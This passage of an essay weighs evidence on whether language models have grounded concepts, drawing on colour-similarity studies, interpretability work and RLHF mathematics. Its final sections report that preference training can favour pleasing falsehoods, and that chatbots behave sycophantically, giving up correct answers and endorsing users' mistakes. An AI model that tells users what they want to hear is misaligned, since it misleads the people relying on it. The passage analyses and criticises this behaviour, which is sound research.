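The model puts green slightly closer to red than to orange, perhaps because "red" and "green" turn up together in sentences about apples and traffic lights. Since the two scales have nothing to do with each other, the researcher compares only the ranks. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that the ranks agreed completely. Three pairs prove very little, because one random ordering in six would match people's perfectly, but 50 colour words would give 1,225 pairs. The method never compares a vector with a colour. It compares one pattern of distances with another.

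In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could use such a structure. They gave base models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families prompts containing small grids of 0s, with a single 1 marking a position, each followed by a word such as "left". The prompts gave examples of some directions, and the model had to name others that had not yet been shown in a grid. They did the same with colours, writing each as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The largest GPT-3 model did far better than the smaller models.

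Web pages contain many colour codes, so the model might have memorised some. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole system, so that "left" might go with a mark at the top of the grid and "right" with one at the bottom. The model would not have learned this arrangement from text, but the directions were still related to one another in the usual way. The largest model did much better on rotated systems than on systems in which the researchers had assigned the words at random. It had apparently learned how directions are related and needed only a few examples to apply those relations to a new arrangement. However, the grids were still text, so the model had connected words with other symbols and not with actual left or right.

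Pavlick drew a more general lesson in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023). She argued that if researchers can find no measurable difference between the concepts of a text-only model and those of a model connected to the world, there is little reason to claim that the connection matters. The argument is reasonable for her question, which was whether language models can help to explain human behaviour, but it doesn't apply to what the concepts are about. Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth would organise their concepts in exactly the same way but think about different liquids.

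### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Colour words are few and unusually orderly, but Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, made a similar comparison for 20,000 common English words. Instead of people's ratings, they used vectors that other programs had computed for the items in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They fitted a mapping from a language model's vectors to the database's on 16,000 of the words and tested it on the remaining 4,000. With their best model, the right item was among the 50 nearest to the mapped vector for more than 60% of the test words, compared with about 1% for guessing. Within each of four families of models, larger models generally matched the database better.

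Christiansen and colleagues concluded that models come to understand language partially, in a non-trivial sense. But the database and the training text both record what people have written down, so we should expect some agreement between them even if a model has learned only how people write about things. Comparing models with what people do when nobody is writing would be more informative.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made several such comparisons, all with base models. Their main model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They prompted it with a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description for it to complete in the same way. For "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", it should write "moon". Descriptions avoid the ambiguity of words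 such as "bat", and several descriptions can pick out the same thing. For 1,854 everyday objects, the model gave the exact word expected 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

Ningyu Xu and colleagues tested whether the model was only copying answers from its prompt by putting the test description among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the proper word, so it was doing more than copying. They take this as evidence that the model infers a concept from its relations to others. But the other examples may simply have shown the model what the task was and made the random letters look like a mistake.

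They then recorded the model's vector at the arrow, just before it produced the word, and calculated the distances between these vectors. The pattern of distances hardly depended on which examples the prompt contained, as long as there were enough of them. With 24 examples, the pattern correlated at 0.97 with the one from 120 examples. Of the 67 models they tested, those whose patterns were most like Llama's tended to score higher on other tests of language and reasoning.

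The vectors predicted several kinds of human judgement:

| What people did | How well the model's vectors predicted it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rated how similar the words in 999 pairs were | Correlation of 0.78 | 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector |
| Picked the odd one out of three pictured objects | 52.4% of choices | 33.3% by guessing; about 67.7% is the most that people's own consistency allows |
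| Sorted objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food | 90.6% of objects | 77.9% for FastText |
| Rated things on a scale, such as animals by speed | Median correlation of 0.82 over 52 scales | The weakest result was for rating clothes by age |

The second row is the most striking, because people had looked at pictures and the model was trained without any. The vectors did worst on choices that people based on colour or texture.

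The brain comparison used scans of three people looking at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects. For each small region of the brain, Ningyu Xu and colleagues fitted an equation that predicted its activity from the model's vector for the pictured object, then tested the equation on objects they had left out of the fitting. The predictions succeeded across much of the visual system, including regions that respond especially to faces, bodies or places. In regions that handle early stages of vision, however, vectors derived from people's own similarity judgements explained some activity that the model's vectors could not.

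A brain region that responds to faces will be active when someone looks at a face, and a model that has learned from text which things have faces contains enough information to predict that activity. Because the researchers fitted a separate equation for each region, success shows that the model's vectors contain information related to the brain's activity, but not that the model and the brain process that information in the same way. All the models in the study were base models, so training on text was enough to produce the match without human feedback.

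An earlier study, by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues in 2023, suggested that models' concepts are less stable than people's. It used three psychological tasks to estimate how people and language models organise a set of tools, reptiles and amphibians. People's answers showed much the same organisation in every task. A model's answers resembled people's within each task, but the model seemed to organise the concepts differently from one task to the next. An Alignment Forum post about the study suggests that people's concepts stay stable because people have handled and seen such things, and that models lack this experience. The stable distances in Llama 3 are evidence against that explanation, but they are not decisive, because they came from varying the examples in one task rather than changing the task. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also caution that a model need not draw on these vectors when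 it writes ordinary text. A model could therefore have well-organised concepts and still answer questions inconsistently.

### Smells, textures and movements

Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked chatbots directly about the sensory side of concepts. They compared the answers with two collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, for about 4,400 words found in both. Some questions were about general properties, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is. Others were about the senses ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?") or about actions with different parts of the body.

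The chatbots were the mid-2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini. At first they responded that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed the question to how much *human beings* experience a flower by smelling. The change was sensible, but it means the ratings measure what a chatbot can report about human experience, much as a person who had never been able to smell might report that flowers are for smelling.

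People disagree with one another about such questions too. So Qihui Xu and colleagues checked whether a chatbot agreed with an individual person less well than another person did. The table gives the number of questions on which they found no good evidence that it did:

| Kind of question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General properties (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
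| Actions (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four did best on the general properties. GPT-4 also matched people on sight, touch, taste and internal sensations such as hunger, but not on hearing or smell. The team suggest that results on actions may have been poor because people seldom write about movements everybody already knows how to make, such as picking up a cup, or because concepts of actions depend more on having a body.

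GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned from text alone. The team's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reports large differences between the two OpenAI models on some measures. When rating how strongly people experience a thing by seeing it, GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.27 with human ratings and GPT-4 had 0.76. For how easy a thing is to imagine, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.91.

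GPT-4 was probably also larger than GPT-3.5 and differed in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so the researchers could not attribute all of the improvement to training on images. Instead, they tested whether GPT-4 had improved most on the questions closest to vision, measured by how well people's ratings on each question correlated with their ratings for sight. Closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. This fits the idea that learning from images helps, and that the benefit extends beyond sight to related properties such as how things feel to the touch.

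Two details in the same paper weaken the explanation. First, GPT-4 agreed with individual people's taste ratings about as well as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 did far worse. Pictures are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 this, because people's ratings for taste have almost no correlation with their ratings for sight. Second, Qihui Xu and colleagues report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4. They take this to support their main finding, that sensory and motor features are hard for models to learn. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so if it equals GPT-4, more text or better training must be able to do much of what the team credit to images.

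Some of the failures may also come more from how models answer than from what they have learned. GPT-3.5's ratings of how concrete things are correlated with people's at 0.71, but its ratings of how easy things are to imagine matched people's poorly, which is odd because people's ratings of both are closely tied to sight. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a study of how the sensory associations of ambiguous words change with context, cites evidence that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improves a model's sensory judgements about words. That training may have taught the model new facts about smells and textures, or how to report what it had already learned from text.

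In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far language can be separated from sensory experience. People write that lemons are sour and velvet is soft, so a text-trained model has access to much of what people learn through their senses. On this view, a test of learning "from language alone" partly measures how much sensory information language contains.

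All four systems were chatbots, and their training may have included feedback from people who had smelled flowers. Qihui Xu and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because developers usually penalise a chatbot during feedback training for moving too far from the original model. But the penalty limits only the total amount of change, so a small change could still affect answers about smells. Results from base models are therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from text, while these chatbots' results better show what users will encounter.

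### What congenitally blind people know about colour

People blind from birth are the nearest human comparison, and the two teams describe their knowledge of colour in opposite ways. Ningyu Xu and colleagues say that it differs markedly from sighted people's knowledge and is acquired mainly by inference. Qihui Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. Both descriptions can be accurate, because blind people's knowledge of colour can resemble sighted people's in some respects and differ in others.

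Many congenitally blind people judge that orange is closer to red than to green, and some can place the main colours in roughly the order of a colour wheel, though blind people's judgements vary more than sighted people's. Knowing how colours are related is separate from knowing what colour particular things are. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of familiar animals. The two groups agreed well about size, fairly well about shape and least about colour. An animal's colour is easy to put into words, so blind people could in principle have learned it from conversation, but they seemed instead to work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is.

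A third thing to know is why objects have their colours. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and others found that blind people were less sure than sighted people of the usual colours of many objects, but reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups expected two fruits of the same kind to share a colour, but not two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects on an imaginary island, which they could not have heard about before.

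The results for models show a similar division. Abdou and colleagues found that models trained on text had learned a fair amount about how colour words are related. But the models that Ningyu Xu and colleagues studied were weak at recognising that two objects are alike in colour, such as a strawberry and a fire engine. Someone who can see notices this likeness at once, but few sentences mention strawberries and fire engines together.

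Nobody would conclude that a blind woman lacks the concept of red because she is unsure what colour a flamingo is, even though her conception of red lacks something that a sighted person's contains. A model's weakness about colour likewise doesn't show that it lacks the concept, unless someone can explain what the blind woman has that the model is missing. Her other senses and her dealings with coloured things are plausible candidates, but testing how well she ranks colours doesn't measure either.

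### Newman's objection

An objection from 1928 suggests that even if a future model matched people perfectly, on colours and everything else, the match could not settle whether its vector for "red" is about red. Bertrand Russell had argued that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related. The mathematician Max Newman replied that knowing only this structure would tell us almost nothing, because any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like.

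The ratings for red, orange and green, for example, are 2, 7 and 9, and three villages along a straight road can be 2, 7 and 9 kilometres apart. A set of three vectors with matching distances would fit the villages just as well as the colours. Newman's point was more radical, because it doesn't require things that already have matching distances. We can define a relation on which a kettle and the moon are 2 apart, the moon and last Tuesday 7, and the kettle and last Tuesday 9. The relation is useless, but it exists. So if the claim is only that *some* relation among these things has the same structure as the vectors, it is true of any three things.

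Newman saw that specifying the relation would solve the problem. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) does this by comparing word vectors and brain scans on the same relation, which is which items are nearest to which. Most pairs of structures would not match on that relation, so finding a match is not trivial. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that we cannot simply invent the distances inside a language model. They are angles between vectors, and the model uses them when it draws analogies.

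This answer works well for the kettle but not for the villages, which really are those distances apart. Adding more concepts helps, because any county's map is very unlikely to match the relations among two thousand everyday objects. It does not help when two subject matters share a structure, as water and its double on Twin Earth do. It also doesn't explain why resemblance in colour is the relation that matters. If the researcher chooses that relation, she has decided what the vectors are about, just as a reader decides what a row of pebbles stands for.

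All these studies match language models to ratings, a database, a brain scan or the vectors of a vision model, which are themselves representations. Søgaard calls a link to some representation of the world "weak" referential semantics and a link to the world itself "strong", and he claims evidence only for the weak kind.

One of Søgaard's arguments concerns translation. Researchers have taken word vectors learned separately from texts in two languages and aligned them without using any known translations, so that the English "dog", for example, lands near the Danish "hund". Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words. But the procedure seems to use just those relations. Danes and English people keep similar pets and write similar things about them, so their words fall into similar patterns, and a program can match the patterns without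 any link between "hund" and actual dogs.

A better way to single out one match among many is to look at how the system uses it. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea set out conditions under which a correspondence gives a system's states their content. In Søgaard's summary, the system must be sensitive to the relation among its own states, the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the system, and the correspondence must directly explain why the system succeeds at its task. For example, a tourist's map might match both Paris and the veins of some leaf, but only the match with Paris explains why she finds her hotel.

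Søgaard thinks that language models meet these conditions. As evidence, he cites studies in which models perform better the more their structure resembles that of other languages or of databases of facts. Frances Egan has objected that whether an explanation counts as direct may depend on the interests of the person giving it, in which case directness cannot be what gives a state its content.

The difficulty is greater for a base model, whose task is to predict words. Its vectors for "red" and "orange" help it do this because they match how people use these words. The vectors also match the colours, but this seems to help the model only indirectly, because people who could see the colours wrote the text. Whether the vectors are about colours or about colour words depends on what counts as direct help, and more precise measurements of the match won't settle that. The difficulty may be smaller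 for chatbots, because their job doesn't concern only words.

### The Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), was concerned with what a thinker can do with concepts. Under his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. In the earlier example, someone who can think that the calf is red and the ankle is swollen must also be able to think that the calf is swollen and the ankle is red. Someone who couldn't would not really have separate concepts of the calf and of redness, and her thought that the calf is red would be a single response to red calves.

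Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is a prime number". Elisabeth Camp argued against this exception in 2004. We understand the sentence well enough to draw conclusions from it (if Caesar is a prime number, he is a number), and we rely on this ability when we interpret metaphors such as "Life's but a walking shadow". Under this strong version of Evans's requirement, a thinker must be able to combine any subject with any predicate.

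In a 2009 paper, Camp proposed that a creature with concepts need only be able to think *many* of the thoughts that recombining its abilities would allow, so an animal with some blind spots may qualify. But Camp added a stricter condition, that the creature must be able to think these thoughts when it is not faced with the things they are about. For example, an animal that can register a leopard in a tree and a snake in the grass would be recombining its abilities if it could also register a snake in the tree. If it could do so only while looking at the snake, it would not yet have concepts in Camp's sense.

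Language models easily meet the strong version of the constraint if it applies only to sentences. A chatbot asked whether Caesar is a prime number will explain why he isn't, and even a base model can continue a story about a swollen idea or an itchy Tuesday. But the constraint is about thoughts, so we would need to know whether a model's internal states also recombine.

There is some evidence that language models can combine concepts. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of "the tall, symmetric, pyramidal peak of the Matterhorn". If each of these properties has its own direction in the model's activity, the model can represent them all at once when its activity shifts along each direction. When Ningyu Xu and colleagues shuffled the words in their descriptions of concepts, their base model found the right concept less often, so it was using the order of the words and not only their combined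 associations.

Evans requires more than registering several features at once. The directions for calf, ankle, red and swollen might all be active whether the calf is red and the ankle swollen or the other way round, so a system that kept only a list of active directions could not distinguish these cases. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt looked for a solution inside base models from the Pythia and Llama families. They gave the models short texts saying, for example, which city each of two people lived in, and found that the models marked each person and the right city with matching components in their vectors. When the researchers swapped these components, the models' answers about who lived where also swapped. This is close to what the Generality Constraint requires, at least for simple statements of this kind.

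It is less clear how Camp's other condition applies. In one sense a text-trained model meets it automatically, because it is never faced with a calf or a snake. In another sense everything the model does is a reaction to its prompt. If a user mentions only a rash and a medical chatbot asks about tick bites, the chatbot has brought up something that was not in the prompt, but the prompt caused it to do so. An agent working on a task for hours has more opportunity to return to a topic unprompted. Camp wanted to capture flexible, self-directed thought, and how self-directed a system is depends more on the software around the model than on what the model has learned from text.

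### Defining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven chatbots could define a concept but fail to use it, like a student who recites the definition of a sonnet and then fails to recognise one. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers asked each chatbot to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a chatbot had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being one.

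In the best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in the missing word of a poem in that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It was then asked whether its word rhymed, and it answered no.

The researchers reported failures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is what guessing would produce:

failure rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy by guessing).

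The average rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a rate of 0.55 for recognising examples corresponds to an accuracy of 72.5%, not 45%. In another test, the chatbots produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether it was one. Some often disagreed with themselves, while others hardly ever did.

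Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such failures make ordinary exams unsuitable for chatbots. We accept a few good answers as evidence of a person's understanding because we know how people misunderstand, and in their view nobody who could give these definitions would make these mistakes. But they did not give the same tasks to people who had passed the same definition test, and teachers know plenty of students who can define a term but not use it. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how far the failures are peculiar to machines. Some tasks also put chatbots at a disadvantage. A model receives words as tokens and never hears them, so a mistake about rhyme may reflect its lack of access to sounds more than its concept of a rhyme scheme.

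The seven chatbots were released in 2024 and early 2025, so the rates aren't estimates for the systems of 2026. The distinction between defining a concept and applying it doesn't depend on the rates. A system that has learned only how words relate to other words should be better at giving definitions, which consist of such relations, than at recognising instances.

A chatbot that misapplies a concept may still have it. In Burge's example, a patient who applies "arthritis" to his thigh has the concept but misapplies it. If every misapplication showed that the thinker lacked the concept, nobody could misapply one. A chatbot that classifies three sonnets in four correctly might likewise have the concept of a sonnet but an unreliable way of recognising them. Chatbots that contradict themselves pose a more serious problem. Someone who takes a word to rhyme will normally use it as a rhyme and defend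 it as one, at least until she notices something wrong. If a chatbot supplies a word as a rhyme in one message and rejects it in the next, with no new information, it may never have taken the word either to rhyme or not to rhyme.

### What the Golden Gate Bridge feature leaves unproved

These experiments infer a model's concepts from its answers or from distances between its vectors. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet offers a more direct test, because Anthropic's researchers could look at a single supposed concept and interfere with it.

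The feature described earlier responds to the bridge in many forms, and only that bridge triggers its strongest responses. A sceptic can still reply that any system that predicts text well will contain something that rises and falls with mentions of the bridge, just as part of a good barometer rises and falls with the weather. Beckmann and Queloz therefore also ask whether the feature helps produce the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds.

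Amplifying the feature made Claude claim to be the bridge and steer conversations on any subject back to it. From this they conclude that the model uses the feature.

Amplification can't establish that, because it held the feature so far above its usual maximum that the model entered a state it would never reach by itself. A surgeon who stimulates part of a patient's brain and makes her smell burning toast learns that activity there can cause the experience, but not how the patient normally recognises toast. It would be stronger evidence if switching the feature off left the model unable to answer questions about this bridge but still able to answer questions about others. If switching it off had little effect, the model might still normally use the feature, since it might hold the same information in several places.

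Views differ on what counts as a mistake. When Claude called itself the Golden Gate Bridge, it was wrong, and its users could say so. Beckmann and Queloz note that this is enough on some views, because having concepts only requires being open to correction by others. Other views explain mistakes by a state's function, as with the frog that responds to a bee. Beckmann and Queloz accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives features functions too.

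The problem with the frog applies here too. Claude 3 Sonnet also has a feature that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. Its response to wormholes may be a mistake if its function is to register transport infrastructure, but not if its function is to register anything that takes people from one place to another. We cannot tell which function it has from a list of what activates it, because the list will include any mistakes. We would have to know which of the feature's effects led training to keep it.

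According to Beckmann and Queloz, a base model learns to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions of the next token. They compare this to the pragmatist idea that we test concepts by their consequences, but for a base model the only consequence is a better or worse prediction. If a novelist moved the Golden Gate Bridge to Seattle, a feature would be fully successful if it helped predict the novel's next sentence, and would fail if it kept the bridge in San Francisco.

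## Human feedback as a source of right and wrong answers, from 2022

When a base model continues a novel in which the Golden Gate Bridge stands in Seattle, it is not penalized for leaving the bridge there. Developers can then pay people to compare a chatbot's answers and train the model on their preferences. If those people know where the bridge is, this training can penalize a false answer. It became standard after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Philosophers disagree about whether it gives a model's internal states something to be right or wrong about.

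### Why a model's history might matter

Philosophers who hold functional theories of content think that a language model's past affects what its states are about, even though only its weights and input affect what it writes. On their view, a state can misrepresent only if it has a function that it can fail to perform, and its function depends on why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the usual explanation, which is that today's hearts exist because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping. A heart that thumps without pumping therefore fails to perform its function. Training might give a chatbot's states functions in much the way that evolution gave one to the frog's fly detector.

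Butlin used this idea in 2021 to distinguish chatbots from base models. In his view, a state describes the world only if its function is, roughly, to convey or store information about it, and the parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for. We can therefore work out what a system's states are likely to be about from the information it needs to do its job. A medical chatbot's job is to reach a likely diagnosis and recommend what to do, which might include alerting the emergency services. The most likely way to do this is to build up a record of the user's condition during the conversation, such as that he has a red patch on his calf and lives in the tropics. If the record is wrong, the advice will probably be wrong too. So the chatbot would have states about skin, although it receives only text.

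GPT-3's task was to continue a text in a likely way, which apparently required information only about words. Butlin considered the objection that GPT-3 had correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test. It might, for example, correctly answer "Richard I" when asked who was King of England immediately before John. But a state representing John as Richard's successor would explain this answer no better than a state representing sentences saying so as common. Butlin favoured the explanation based on common sentences, partly because he expected GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions.

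People also used GPT-3 to find things out, but Butlin's account treats this as an expedient function rather than a proper one. An artefact's proper function is the intended job that guided its makers when they produced or modified it, and so helps explain its properties. An expedient function is a use that had no such influence, such as propping a door open with a dictionary. Butlin held that only proper functions fix content, because we appeal to content to explain dispositions that an earlier process of selection has shaped. Asking GPT-3 about rashes would therefore not give it states about rashes.

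Butlin's distinction is still useful, although he later changed his position on base models. He imagined a chatbot designed for medicine, but developers made the chatbots that people came to use by modifying base models much like GPT-3. Since modification can also create proper functions, we need to know what this modification selects.

### How preferences become probabilities

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its training followed the RLHF recipe outlined earlier, which can be stated more exactly:

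1. Supervised fine-tuning produces the starting policy, where a policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to each prompt.
2. People compare several of this model's answers to the same prompt.
3. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the differences between scores predict people's choices.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

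In the third step, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and about 0.73 if A scores 1 point more than B. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

In the fourth step, training aims for the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. In the best possible policy under these terms,

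trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This follows because, at the best compromise, nothing is gained by shifting a little more probability from one answer to another. The extra reward from doing so would exactly equal the extra penalty. For two answers, the balance comes when

ln(trained odds of A to B) = ln(starting odds of A to B) + (r_A − r_B)/β.

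Methods that skip the reward model aim for the same policy.

Suppose a user describes a rash and hopes that it is nothing. One possible answer says, pleasingly but falsely, that it will clear up by itself. The other says, truly, that he needs treatment. Raters prefer the false answer 60% of the time, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405. If the two answers start out equally probable and β is 0.1, the trained odds are

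exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

The trained model favours the false answer by about 58 to 1. If these are the only two answers, the probability of the true one has fallen from 50% to less than 2%, even though raters chose it 40% of the time. The effect depends heavily on β:

| How often raters prefer the false answer | Odds of false to true if β = 1 | Odds of false to true if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
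| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |

These are the odds under the ideal policy, and actual training may stop well short of it. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it learns general tendencies instead of a separate preference for each pair. The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy had favoured the true answer by 100 to 1, the same reward with β at 0.1 would have left the true answer ahead by about 1.7 to 1. If the two answers had started out equally likely and 60% of raters had preferred the true one, it would have finished 58 to 1 ahead.

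### The argument from preference training

In the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have internal states that are about the world, whether or not anyone interprets them that way. They distinguish five senses of grounding and focus on referential grounding, the one that connects a representation to the thing itself. They set two conditions for it. The state must have an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information. They think models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

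They consider the first condition the easier one, because people who have dealt with the world wrote the training text. A draft from June 2025 adds that even the arrangement of words carries information about the world. The clauses in "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"), for example, follow the order of the events.

The first condition can't be enough, because every effect carries some information about its causes. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise separates the question of how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses from the question of how the vectors it computes with can be about things. The second condition is meant to answer the second question.

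To show how a model could meet it, the June 2025 draft imagines judges who compare answers only for accuracy, and a method that trains the model directly on their choices. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The judges prefer answers that contain more truth and fewer falsehoods.
2. Training strengthens the internal states that help the model to produce such answers.
3. Those states help because they carry information about the world, such as which rashes need treatment.
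4. Carrying this information therefore explains why training kept them, and has become their function.
5. A state with this function is about the world, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry the information correctly.

A state in a model can have the function of registering shingles even if it is sometimes wrong, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness can also give states functions that concern the world, because whether advice helps or harms someone depends on more than its wording.

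The third step needs its own evidence, because judges who compare answers for accuracy might only teach a model to say less or to add "this may vary" to every sentence. The model would then make fewer false claims without acquiring any state that registers rashes. To rule this out, researchers would need to find the states that training strengthened and show that the better answers depend on the information in them.

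Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is not what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if such a relatively marginal procedure determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is separate from being impressive, since a simple animal can have states about its surroundings, and a system could produce impressive output without any such states. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related doubt about the earlier preprint: if grounding is not evidence of understanding, it is unclear what grounding adds, and models might succeed just as well without it. On a functional theory, grounding adds a standard of correctness that belongs to the system. Without that standard, a chatbot's claim about a rash might be false as its readers interpret it, but nothing inside the chatbot would have gone wrong.

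The two conditions may be easy to meet. In a comment on the Brains Blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that people also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a steady temperature, so that those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents temperature, because they don't claim that content amounts to understanding or having a mind. But if so, their conclusion falls well short of showing that chatbots have concepts. To have concepts, a chatbot would also need to combine its states about rashes with others in many different thoughts, which an oven controller cannot do.

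### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training on text prediction can sometimes be enough. If they are right, some base models have states about the world too. In the June 2025 draft, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it may fulfil by doing so. The same situation can be described in many ways. Thousands of sentences could report that a man has shingles, and a model that can't memorise them all will predict better if it has a state that registers what they have in common, so training would favour that state.

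Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, it predicted moves that fitted the altered board. So the model used these internal states, and presumably learned them because they helped it predict legal moves.

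Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and exact rules. The list of moves in Othello also settles what is on every square, while a patient's description doesn't settle what is on his skin. A system that tracks the moves correctly therefore cannot be wrong about the position. A computer generated many of the games used to train such models by choosing legal moves at random, and nobody played them on a real board. The models' states are about positions in a game, which may count as something beyond language but is very different from a rash on someone's calf.

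Ordinary text also includes fiction, lies and errors. A novel in which a character has shingles will help to train the same state as a medical report. So prediction seems to favour keeping track of the situation a text describes, whether or not it is real. This is more than keeping track of words, but the state would work perfectly well if it registered shingles in a character who never existed, or in a patient who was lying.

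The June 2025 draft also suggests that a prompt can briefly give a model a task that concerns the world. When Patel and Pavlick gave models examples of colour words paired with colour codes, success depended on getting the colours right. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that the examples in such a prompt select patterns of activity while the model processes it. This stretches the idea of selection a good deal, since the weights don't change and the patterns disappear afterwards.

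### Selected for truth or for approval

The argument from preference training assumes judges who always choose the more accurate answer. Training works the same way when raters sometimes choose a less accurate one, as they do in the worked case. There, it strengthens whatever states help the model to say that the rash will clear up by itself. If selection creates functions, these states seem to have acquired the function of producing answers that people like.

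The problem remains even if raters nearly always choose true answers. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls fall through a series of holes, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Training may similarly select true answers for being pleasing. We can tell whether it selects for truth or for approval only by looking at cases where raters approve of a false answer or reject a true one.

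Developers do not always put truth first when they collect human feedback. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to treat helpfulness to the user as more important than truthfulness, but it reversed this order for the final evaluation. The training still made the model more accurate in some respects. On tasks where answers should have relied only on a text in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

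Human feedback can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that chatbots often gave up correct answers when users doubted them, examined the human preferences used in this kind of training. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though truthfulness counted in an answer's favour too. They then took a reward model used to train the chatbot Claude 2 and tested it on questions from users who held false beliefs. It scored an answer that endorsed the mistake above a brief correction 95% of the time. A fuller correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored lower nearly half the time. Feedback wasn't the only cause, since the chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement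 learning began.

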